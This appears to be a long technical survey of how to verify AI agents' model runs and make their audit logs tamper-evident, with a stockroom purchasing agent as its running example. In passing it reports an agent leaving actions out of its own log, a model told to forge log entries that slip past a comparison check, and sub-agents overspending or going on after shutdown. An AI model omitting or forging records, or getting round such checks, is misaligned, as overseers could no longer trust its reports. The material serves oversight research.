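Solberg's system takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a run of a 32-billion-weight model over 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The proof costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself. A year earlier, *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a smaller model. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, whereas Solberg's system proves the whole text at once.

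If each review used 4,096 tokens, proving all 5,000 of the firm's daily reviews would keep six graphics processors busy and cost $320 a day. That is less than 0.2% of what the agent spends but about 140 times the cost of the reviews. The proofs would fill about 700 gigabytes a day. Checking a proof takes 19 seconds, and an order that had to wait for its proof to be generated and checked would be nearly two minutes late.

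Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model. The stockroom would reach that number in four days, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion of them. By default, it proves only the next token after a text of 1,024 tokens. That could be enough for a reviewer that answers "allow" or "block" without reasoning first. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) report in *Maverick* that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token and about 21 seconds to check the proof. Solberg reports that it works faster in batches of 24, averaging about nine seconds per text. At that rate, one processor could keep up with the stockroom, though each order would wait several minutes for its batch.

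A proof also covers only the version of the model that the provider can express in exact arithmetic. Solberg's version replaces decimals with whole numbers, and its top choice for the next token matches the original model's 86.3% of the time on a standard text. A provider would have to use this version for the real reviews, and it might decide some orders differently than the original would.

### Proving that one action meets the rules

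The supplier only needs proof that the order obeys the agreed rules, which is far easier to produce than proof of which model chose the gloves. In June, Gabbay (2026) proposed in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* that agents attach such proof of compliance to important actions.

Gabbay translates a rule into a formula that equals zero if the action obeys the rule and is positive otherwise. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of terms that are never negative is zero only if every term is zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is zero. A limit becomes 0 if the action respects it and 1 if it doesn't.

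Suppose the firm may buy product 412 or 413, the total must equal quantity times price, and it may not exceed $200. The formula is:

(code − 412)² × (code − 413)² + (quantity × price − total)² + (0 if total ≤ 200, otherwise 1)

For five boxes of product 412 at $38, every term is zero. If the agent orders large gloves with the code 420, the first term is 8² × 7², or 3,136, and the order fails. If the price is $42, the last term is 1 and the order fails too.

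The supplier could simply compute this formula, since it knows everything in the order. The proof becomes useful when part of the data is private:

1. The firm and the supplier fix the rule, and a compiler turns it into equations.
2. The firm's software uses the order and the private data to prove that the equations hold.
3. The agent sends the order with a certificate, which contains the proof, the public data, the version of the rule, and the key and settings for checking the proof.
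4. The supplier's software checks the proof and rejects the order if it fails.

Gabbay gives no timings. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, measured a simpler proof of this kind, which shows that a hidden number is within a limit. The proof is only 608 bytes long and takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1 millisecond to check on one ordinary processor core. Proofs for all the firm's daily orders would take 31 seconds to make and 5 seconds to check. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) extends the idea to proofs that tie together the agent, the request, the circumstances and the policy, but its only evidence that this can work is a prototype.

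The table compares these times with those for whole model runs. It also includes *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), which proved one block of a language model, a small part of a full run.

| What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden number is within a limit (Gopalakrishna) | 0.0062 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| One block of a language model (*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*) | 40.9 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
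| One token from a 400-billion-weight model (FlashProve) | 58.8 seconds | About 21 seconds |
| 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-weight model (Solberg) | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |

Checking a proof can take longer than repeating the work. Anyone who had the model in the second row could rerun the block in 0.09 seconds, half the time it took to check the proof.

With a proof like Gopalakrishna's, the firm could show the supplier that its spending for the day, including the new order, is no more than $250,000, without revealing the actual total. But the proof covers only the number that the firm's software put into it, so it would still be valid if the software left out half the day's orders. Gopalakrishna considers this a bigger obstacle than the computation that proving takes, and suggests combining the proof with an attestation that a particular program read the number from the accounts.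 This requires trusting the hardware again, and so far Gopalakrishna has tested the combination only with a mock attestation service.

### Running the computation again

Someone with the same program and data can also run the computation again and compare the answers. This takes no special hardware or mathematics, and repeating every review would add only $2.30 to the firm's daily bill. However, the firm has to trust the company that repeats the work, because that company must have the model's weights and see the orders. If several companies repeat it, one honest company is enough to expose a wrong answer, but each additional company could also leak the firm's data.

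Merbaum and colleagues found a way to check a large public model's computations on a small computer. A server does the multiplications that make up most of the work, and the customer's computer does the rest and tests random combinations of the server's results. With this method, a laptop produced 7 to 15 checked tokens a second from a model it could not have run by itself, the same 400-billion-weight model that FlashProve handles.

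Repeating a random sample is cheaper still. If the firm reruns a share q of the reviews and the provider cheats n times, the chance of catching it at least once is:

chance of catching the provider = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1%, the firm reruns 50 reviews a day and has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching a provider that cheats 300 times. A provider that cheats on every order reaches 300 in less than an hour and a half, while one that cheats on one order in a hundred takes six days. A provider that cheats only once has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

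The firm must receive the verdicts before it chooses which reviews to repeat, because a provider that knew the choice in advance could do only those reviews properly.

Sampling also works within a single run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all intermediate results, then reveals those along a random path through the model so the customer can recompute them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.44 milliseconds. An older system, zkLLM, needed 388.3 seconds to prove a full run of a 7-billion-weight model. This faster method gives a weaker guarantee, since a provider that altered only a few results might go undetected.

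### When cheating doesn't pay

A low checking rate can be enough if the penalty is high. Let G be what the provider gains by cheating on one review and L the penalty it pays if the firm catches it. A provider that the firm catches also loses the gain. On average, one act of cheating therefore earns:

(1 − q) × G − q × L

This is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, when q is greater than G/(G + L).

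If a smaller model saves the provider 2 cents per review and the penalty is $2, the threshold is 0.02/2.02, or 0.99%, so checking 1% of reviews is just enough. But if a thief offers the provider $100 to approve one bad order, the firm would have to check more than 98% of reviews with the same penalty. To keep checking only 1%, it would need a penalty of more than $9,900.

The firm must also be able to collect the penalty. A provider with few assets could take the $100, close down and return under a new name, so the firm might ask for a deposit. The formula also assumes that checking a dishonest review always exposes it. If checking exposes only half of them, the firm has to check twice as many reviews.

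A small model may well give the same verdict as a large one on most orders, so the firm could miss most substitutions if it compares only the verdicts. It needs to compare something more detailed, such as the scores behind the verdicts, but these can differ even when everyone is honest.

### Why honest runs can differ

Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

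A language model does billions of such additions. The order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling at the time. The resulting differences are usually too small to notice, but they can change the verdict if "allow" and "block" have almost the same score. In a longer answer, one different token changes the text the model reads next, so the rest may differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found different answers even when the model always picked the token with the highest score.

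Many models pick tokens partly at random, so both machines must also use the same random numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example of how this can fail. Some software skips the random draw when only one token is possible, so a second machine that makes the draw anyway will be one number ahead for the rest of the answer.

One solution is to make all honest runs identical. *EigenAI* (2026) controls the sources of variation so that two runs match to the last bit, because a single differing bit would break its dispute process. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text as usual, then replays it with a fixed order of operations and rolls back if the two don't match. It doesn't need the new low-level software that other methods do, but a provider would still have to change how it serves its model.

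The other solution is to accept small differences. The firm would need a tolerance wide enough to avoid penalizing honest providers, which leaves some room for cheating. It would probably detect a crude substitute for the large model, but it might miss a slightly compressed copy.

Rerunning an entire agent is harder than rerunning a reviewer. If the supplier has changed its prices since the order, an honest agent may buy something else when it visits the supplier's page again. The person checking therefore needs a copy of everything the agent read.

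### Correct runs and bad decisions

An AI reviewer can run as promised and still approve gloves in the wrong size. In Anthropic's March tests, its reviewer missed 17% of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Attestation, a proof or a second run would have shown only that the right model made those decisions. Likewise, if a supplier's false claim persuades the agent to buy the $95 gloves, a proof shows only that the agent's model read the claim and chose the gloves. Gabbay says that certificates also don't prove that the policy was wisely chosen.

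A provider can, however, prove how well its model does on a test. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the model's weights before an auditor chooses the test cases, so it can't tune the model to them. For a 13-billion-weight model and a 512-token test, the main operations take an estimated 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check, based on adding up measurements of the separate parts. The firm could have an auditor include bad orders in the test, then require proof that the same model reviews its real orders. The firm would then know how often the reviewer is wrong, but not whether it was wrong about today's glove order.

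## Audit logs that show alteration and omission

When the wrong gloves arrive, the firm needs a record of what its agent read, ordered and paid for. Agent software usually writes that record to an ordinary file, which anyone with enough access to the server, including whoever caused the mistake, can edit. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect edits, though it doesn't prevent them.

### A chain of three orders

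The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on both the entry and the previous hash. In a toy version, the software multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the new order's price in dollars and keeps the last two digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so the software starts from 0.

| Entry | Price | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $190 | 0 × 3 + 190 = 190 | 90 |
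| 2 | $38 | 90 × 3 + 38 = 308 | 08 |
| 3 | $120 | 8 × 3 + 120 = 144 | 44 |

Suppose someone changes the second price to $83. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 353, so the hash should be 53, but the log has 08. If the forger also replaces 08 with 53, the third hash no longer matches, because 53 × 3 + 120 is 279, which gives 79 instead of the logged 44.

The forger can avoid this by recalculating every later hash, which takes a computer very little time. The whole chain then passes the check. But if the auditor wrote down 44 beforehand, the new ending of 79 reveals the change. A hash chain therefore protects the firm only if someone outside the forger's reach keeps a recent hash.

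Real logs use secure hash functions instead of this toy one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, numbers every log entry and reports the first break in the chain. As in the toy version, someone with full control of the database can rewrite the whole log undetected unless the firm has stored the latest hash elsewhere.

A hash chain also protects only the data that goes into the hashes. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a log format for agents that hashes seven fields, including the tool's name, the cost and the time. The tool's inputs and outputs are in the log but not in the hash. Someone could change a logged product code from medium gloves to large ones, and every hash would still match.

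### One order among a million

The stockroom agent places a million orders in 200 days. If a supplier disputes one, the firm may want to prove that the order is in the log without handing over the other orders. A hash chain is poorly suited to this because the auditor has to follow the chain from the disputed order to the latest hash.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each order, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, until only one hash is left, called the root. Suppose the log holds eight orders and the auditor knows the root. To prove that the third order is in the log, the firm supplies the order and three hashes:

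1. The auditor hashes the third order and combines the result with the hash of the fourth.
2. The auditor combines that with the joint hash of the first and second orders.
3. The auditor combines that with the joint hash of the last four orders and compares the result with the root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one order among 1,048,576 (2^20) takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor learns nothing about the other orders, which could reveal what the firm pays other suppliers.

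*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted Merkle trees, which date from 1979, to logs that keep growing. In a log of 80 million events, the prototype needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that one event was present, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. It processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, fast enough to log a day of the firm's orders in three seconds.

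Crosby and Wallach also showed how a log's operator can prove that the log still contains every earlier entry in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses essentially the same tree. It lets website owners find certificates they never asked for, though it doesn't stop anyone from issuing a false one. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give an example of a log with seven entries, where a single hash is enough to prove that the first four haven't changed. For a million entries, such a proof takes at most 21 hashes.

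### Why outsiders must compare copies

All these proofs depend on the root, and a dishonest log operator can keep two logs with different roots. The operator could show the firm an order for 40 boxes and the auditor an order for 400, and each log would pass every check. Laurie and colleagues warn that their protocol doesn't prevent this, so users have to trust the operator.

The firm and the auditor can expose the lie by comparing roots. If their roots differ for the same log length, the operator has shown them different histories, and its signatures on both roots prove it. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains why such a lie is hard to maintain. The firm accepts a new root only with proof that the new log extends the old one, so the operator must keep the false version going forever, and one comparison can reveal it at any time.

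But somebody has to organize the comparison. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, found that the few existing protocols for it were not ready for near-term use. A single firm can more simply email each evening's root to its auditor and main suppliers, who then all hold the same 32 bytes and learn nothing about the orders.

### Five conditions for a useful audit

An unaltered log may still lack information the auditor needs. Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor can reach a defensible verdict only if the log meets five conditions. The examples in the last column apply these conditions to the stockroom.

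| Condition | What the auditor asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that the agent placed an order, but not for what |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log leaves out two larger orders that the gateway blocked first |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | The log lacks a fact that a rule depends on |
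| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that ordered the gloves, but not the one that told it to |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | An administrator can edit the log without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues grade integrity on four levels: no protection, a log that allows only additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures. Only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

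They also prove that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. The auditor can reach a verdict only if the relevant log entries together contain every fact needed to decide whether the agent followed the rule. If one of those facts appears in none of the entries, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". Adding more entries doesn't help if they also lack that fact.

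For example, one of the firm's gateway rules holds an order if the agent has ordered the same product for the same stockroom in the past 24 hours. If the log doesn't name the stockroom, an auditor who finds two orders for the same gloves within 24 hours can't tell whether the agent repeated an order or ordered for two different stockrooms. The proof assumes, however, that the verdict depends on the missing fact. If the agent ordered those gloves only once in that period, it obeyed the rule whichever stockroom they were for.

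Nian and colleagues report a scan of six open-source agent projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, to show how far current software is from meeting the five conditions. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept a model's input without checking it.

This evidence is indirect because a security flaw is not the same as a gap in a log. The count may also include many false alarms. When Nian and colleagues scanned another agent platform, OpenClaw, with a later version of the same tool, the tool automatically classified 615 of 680 findings as probably false. They built the scanner themselves, and they acknowledge that independent evidence would strengthen their case.

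### Recovering authorship without a log

If several agents write a message together and nobody keeps a log, an auditor may still be able to identify which agent wrote which part. Suppose four of the firm's agents draft an email accepting a supplier's price increase, and the firm wants to know which agent added the acceptance.

Nian and colleagues describe a method that uses a secret key to slightly change how each agent chooses its words. Readers don't notice the change, but an auditor with the keys can look for each agent's statistical pattern. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered most of the order of the agents' passages, scoring 0.91 to 0.95 on a similarity scale.

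In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, the method scored only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result is weak if the score is simply the share of correct guesses. The other methods scored well below chance, which suggests that the scoring is stricter than that.

The firm has to set this up before the agents write anything. The method can't detect an order that left no text, and Nian and colleagues say it can't check rules or repair an altered log.

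### The fourth email

A hash chain covers only the entries that somebody wrote. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) illustrates the problem with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment in advance, and a separate server records each approval.

The agent's log shows three external emails with attachments, and its hash chain and signature are both valid. But the firm's mail gateway, which every external email must go through, shows four from the agent's account.

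The agent may have sent the fourth email in a way that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The approval server has no approval for that email, but without knowing who sent it, the auditor can't say that the agent broke the policy. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. If the gateway recorded which program sends each email, the auditor could settle such cases.

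Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can never establish that all its actions followed the rules. An agent that sends two approved emails produces the same log as one that sends those two and a third without approval, but leaves the third out of the log. Any method that reads only the log must give the same result in both cases, so if it reports that every email had approval, it is wrong in the second case. Signatures don't help, because no entry has been altered.

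Proving a violation takes less evidence. One email that certainly came from the agent is enough, if the approval server's records are complete and contain no approval for it.

### Logs that software writes about itself

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the harness, the program around a model that runs its tools and records what happens. In all 16 agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the record. They then added a hash chain to the programming tool aider and made it falsify its own log in 28 runs. In half, it left out the model's reply, and in the other half, it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

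Logs can omit information even when no one has tampered with them. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, the programming agent SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 logs with one model lacked calls that the model had made. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

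### Receipts from the supplier

The supplier also knows what the agent ordered, and it has no reason to hide the agent's mistakes from the firm. Under AP2, suppliers and payment processors already return signed receipts. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello that extends the idea to any service an agent uses:

1. The firm's public encryption key goes into the signed token that authorizes the agent. The agent can't replace the key without invalidating the token's signature.
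2. The supplier accepts or refuses the order and writes a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of the request and the reply.
3. The supplier encrypts the receipt so that only the firm can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log. Independent witnesses also sign the log's root, which makes it hard for the operator to show different people different histories.
4. The firm looks up the receipts for its agent's token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

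A thief who takes over the agent can falsify the agent's log but can't forge a receipt without the supplier's private key.

Creating a receipt takes 0.45 milliseconds and checking one takes 0.28 milliseconds. For 5,000 orders, the suppliers together need about 2.3 seconds of computing to create the receipts, and the firm needs 1.4 seconds to check them. At 467 bytes each, a day's receipts fill about 2.3 megabytes. Figuera did not measure how long sending a receipt to a public log takes, but the supplier can do that after it answers the agent.

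A supplier that works with the thief can sign a false receipt or none at all. The operator of the public log can also return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten will pass the checks. To guard against an operator withholding receipts, suppliers could send each receipt to several logs, or the firm could download a whole log and search it.

The largest gap is the adoption of receipts, which Figuera put at zero in May because services have no particular reason to issue them. Until services do, the firm can use suppliers' order confirmations and invoices, although unsigned ones are easier to dispute.

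### Matching in both directions

The firm has to compare its agent's log with the receipts in both directions. Suppose the two records look like this:

| Agent's log | Supplier's receipt | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 boxes, $190 | 5 boxes, $190 | The records agree |
| 1 box, $38 | None | The agent invented the order, or the supplier issued no receipt |
| None | 10 boxes, $380 | The log left out an order that broke the $200 limit |
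| 4 boxes, $152 | 5 boxes, $190 | One of the records is wrong |

The firm will miss the $380 order if it only looks for a receipt to match each log entry, and it will miss the $38 entry if it only looks for a log entry to match each receipt. Software can run both checks in moments, as long as the two records share an order number.

Dai and colleagues tested this kind of matching on programming agents. They kept a second record, outside the harness, of every message to and from the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. They fixed the rules for comparing the two records before 84 new runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 original logs. It also found real gaps in 15 of those logs, all caused by SWE-agent's dropped calls.

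In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean logs under the rules set in advance. Dai and colleagues reduced the false alarms to one by adding exceptions after seeing the logs, so the later test is better evidence of the false-alarm rate.

In another test, a model was given the comparison rules and asked to add false log entries that would pass. All 35 entries that repeated a genuine sentence passed, because the comparison checked only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the second record. When each sentence in the second record could match only one log entry, all 50 further attempts failed. The firm needs the same rule for receipts, or one receipt for five boxes could appear to confirm two identical entries.

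The second record is only as reliable as the company that keeps it. As a check, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the record exactly.

### Can an AI model audit the log alone?

A firm without a second record might ask an AI model to look for signs of tampering. Dai and colleagues gave three models 115 original logs and a copy of each with one careful change. Twenty people also read the logs, and three of them judged each one.

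| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Original logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% |

The changes were deliberately hard to spot. A strong model shown both versions side by side had picked out the altered one no more often than chance. Still, Gemini raised so many false alarms that an auditor could hardly use it, despite its high detection rate. If Claude read one log for each day of the year and one had been altered, it would flag about 18 unaltered logs and have roughly an even chance of flagging the altered one.

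Omissions were even harder to detect. Claude flagged 7 of 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but it also flagged 5 of 13 honest logs.

AI readers were much better at explaining what had gone wrong in a run. With access to the logs, the three models identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated how much independent evidence they had, often treating the agent's own account as confirmation. The firm could therefore use ordinary software to match the records and then ask a model to explain the discrepancies.

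### Privacy and storage

A detailed log may contain delivery contacts, prices and private messages. Nian and colleagues point out that keeping such data can conflict with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which require companies to keep no more personal data than they need. But simply deleting an old entry breaks the hash chain.

*aiAuthZ* avoids the conflict by keeping an entry's contents separate from the hashes in the chain. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents, keeps their hash, and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes verification, and the log still shows that the system allowed an action. But an auditor can no longer check the details, so the firm should not erase them while a dispute is possible. The software should also mix a random string into each hash, as AP2 does, and erase that string along with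 the contents.

Crosby and Wallach's tree allows the firm to remove whole entries. The firm could mark each entry with the date it may be deleted, and later use the log to prove that it had removed only entries past their dates. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts entries by default and can reveal them to an auditor one at a time. It explicitly does not guarantee that every action reaches the log.

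Tamper evidence takes up little space. A Merkle tree needs slightly less than two hashes per entry, or about 320 kilobytes for a day of the firm's orders. A second record takes up much more space. In Dai and colleagues' final test, the second record had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, and their version took up 2.78 times as much because it saved repeated copies of some files.

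Public receipts raise another privacy problem. Sello encrypts what the agent ordered, but not which supplier signed the receipt or which token the agent used. A competitor could count a supplier's receipts to estimate how busy the supplier is.

### Standards for agent logs

Several groups are writing standards for parts of this, but none yet covers all of it. The most advanced is SCITT, an IETF project on signed statements in public logs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published in June, sets out its overall design. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, the specification for how software communicates with such a log is with the editors, and the IETF's steering group is due to consider a format for the log's proofs on December 17. SCITT is mainly for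 tracing products such as software. When Figuera surveyed the group's drafts in May, none applied the design to agents' tool calls.

Another IETF working group's draft on agent identity, AIMS, requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao points out that its seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A purchasing log with only these fields could show that the agent placed an order but not for how much, so nobody could use it to check the $200 limit.

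Individuals have submitted other proposals. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes building audit records from existing web formats and authorization standards. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page lists a May draft for signed records of what authorized an agent's action. Anyone can submit such a draft, so its publication doesn't mean the IETF supports it.

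NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft in July on documentation for datasets and models, which leaves complete AI systems to future work, and another in August on evaluation. Zhao recommends that standards require a second, independent writer to log every important kind of action, and regular checks that the two records match. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August, and a European one was awaiting approval in late September.

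### Articles 12 and 19 of the EU's AI Act

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on organizations that use the systems. Like the duty of human oversight, these rules were postponed and take effect in December 2027 and August 2028.

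These rules probably don't apply to the firm's agent. Six months of its logs would contain about 900,000 orders. Stone notes that Article 19 doesn't prescribe a format, and Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Neither Article mentions hash chains or an independent second record, so a provider could probably comply with a log that only its own software writes. The coming European standard may require more.

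## Failures that appear only across many agents

The firm's purchasing agent has $100 left of its $250,000 daily limit. It has divided its work among ten sub-agents, and each has a $100 order to place. All ten read the balance before any of them records an order, so each finds $100 available, approves its own order and sends it. Together they spend $1,000, which puts the agent $900 over its daily limit.

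Every sub-agent had a valid key, every order was under $200, and every supplier was on the approved list. The log accurately records ten checks that passed. But the daily limit applies to the sum of the orders, and each check compared only one order with a balance that was about to change.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on timing. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. Showing them the total may not help much. In one of Heng's experiments, a planner, an executor and a verifier were allowed 20 commands between them. The team exceeded this limit in all five runs when it couldn't see the running total, and in four out of five when it could. When software kept the count and refused the 21st command, the team never exceeded the limit, and its average progress on the task didn't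 fall.

### Reserving the money or splitting it

The firm can keep one ledger that reads the balance and subtracts the order's amount in one indivisible step. The first sub-agent to reach the ledger reserves the $100, and the other nine find a balance of zero. Alternatively, the firm can split the limit in advance, so each sub-agent has its own allowance and doesn't need to know what the others spend.

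| Method | Orders placed | Spent | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sub-agent reads the balance, then orders | 10 | $1,000 | $900 |
| One ledger reserves the money in a single step | 1 | $100 | $0 |
| Each sub-agent gets $10 in advance | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Splitting the last $100 among the sub-agents blocks an order that the firm can afford. The problem is smaller in the morning, when each sub-agent gets $25,000, but a sub-agent that serves a busy stockroom may still run out while the others have money left.

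Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the race with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units and each made one model call costing 23 units. Without protection, they spent 69 units in all 30 trials. They never overspent when they had to reserve the money first or when each had a separate allowance. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the race works but not how often it happens. Khan also found 11 cases of the race in public bug reports about agent software.

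The safe versions rejected calls that the budget could have covered. Nobody knew the cost of a call in advance, so the software reserved 31 units for each. The shared budget then had room for only one call, although two would have cost 46 in total. Splitting the budget gave each agent 20 units, too few to start a call. An order for gloves is easier to handle because the supplier's signed cart lists the price.

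Reserving money slows the agents down because they have to take turns. Khan's bookkeeping takes less than 200 billionths of a second per operation, but only within a single program. If the sub-agents run in different data centers, each order has to wait for a message to reach the ledger and return, and all buying stops if the ledger fails. The ledger should make other agents wait only while it subtracts the money. If they had to wait for each payment to finish, and a payment took four seconds, the tenth order would start 36 seconds late. Splitting the allowance among the sub-agents avoids these delays until one runs out and needs money from another.

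A reservation can also end too early. Suppose a sub-agent reserves $100 and sends its order, but the supplier's server crashes before it replies. If the ledger returns the $100, another sub-agent spends it, and the first order turns out to have gone through, the firm will exceed its limit. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes keeping the money reserved until there is proof that the payment succeeded or had no effect. If the outcome can never be determined, the software writes the money off. The firm may then buy less than it could have, but it stays within its limit.

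### Authority that shrinks at each step

When one agent passes work to another, it also has to pass on some of its authority. The second agent should get only what its task requires, and never more than the first agent has. In the stockroom, a chain of such grants might look like this:

| Agent | Who grants the authority | What it may buy | Limit per order | Further steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
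| Purchasing agent | The firm | Anything on the stock list | $200 | 2 |
| Safety-equipment agent | Purchasing agent | Gloves and goggles | $100 | 1 |
| Glove agent | Safety-equipment agent | Medium gloves, today only | $50 | 0 |

The last column follows *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which uses a number to limit how far agents can pass on authority. The glove agent's zero means it can't pass its authority on.

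*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how software can check such a chain. It starts with the agent that wants to act and works back to the original grant. At each step, it confirms three things:

1. The agent above signed the grant.
2. The grant is no wider than the one above it.
3. Nobody has withdrawn the grant.

Finally, it checks the signature on the original grant. If the glove agent presented a grant for $300 orders, the check would fail because the safety-equipment agent can spend only $100. If the firm withdraws the safety-equipment agent's authority, the glove agent's next order also fails.

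These checks don't stop the group from overspending, because ten sub-agents could each receive the full daily limit. The limit has to be divided among them. In *Concordat* (2026), a software tool for connecting agents, any allowance an agent gives another is subtracted from its own. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could give another minus $50 and end up with $150. The developers fixed this in the next version.

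Instructions can also lose detail as they pass between agents. The buyer may ask for gloves that resist a certain solvent, the purchasing agent may pass on only "medium gloves", and the glove agent may order a kind that the solvent dissolves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an action can be properly authenticated and still have little to do with what the principal originally authorized. It recommends keeping a record of the whole chain and tying each grant to a particular task, but describes this as the shared view of a few early papers, not a settled consensus.

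Common protocols don't yet provide all of this. One of them, A2A, handles communication between agents. *AIP* (2026), which proposed signed chains of this kind in March, reported that A2A had no way to verify the delegating agent's authority, limit what the second agent could do or record the delegation for an audit.

### Permission that changes during the task

An August study for the Australian government by Reid and colleagues gives the example of an agent that checks its permission too early. A company authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. While the agent negotiates over several days, the company realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The company can't cancel the deal on its own and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

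A second check immediately before the agent commits would have caught this. In a chain, every agent needs that check, because an agent that receives a request tends to treat it as already approved. Sub-agents must also stop when the agent that started them stops. Otherwise they may keep ordering after the firm thinks it has shut everything down. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each sub-agent a time limit in case the shutdown signal doesn't reach it.

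A firm may want to suspend an agent's authority without cancelling it. For example, if a web page appears to have misled the purchasing agent, the firm could stop all the agents below that agent from buying while it investigates. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) therefore separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign as a chain of agents grows, because nobody can expect the original buyer to audit an agent several steps away. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. In practice, a company would have to accept the liability on the agent's behalf.

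### Thirteen attacks on a chain of agents

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well signed records can identify a dishonest agent in a chain. The study used teams of four agents and gave each agent only part of the information needed to solve a task. Each agent did what it could without seeing the whole plan, then decided which agent should continue.

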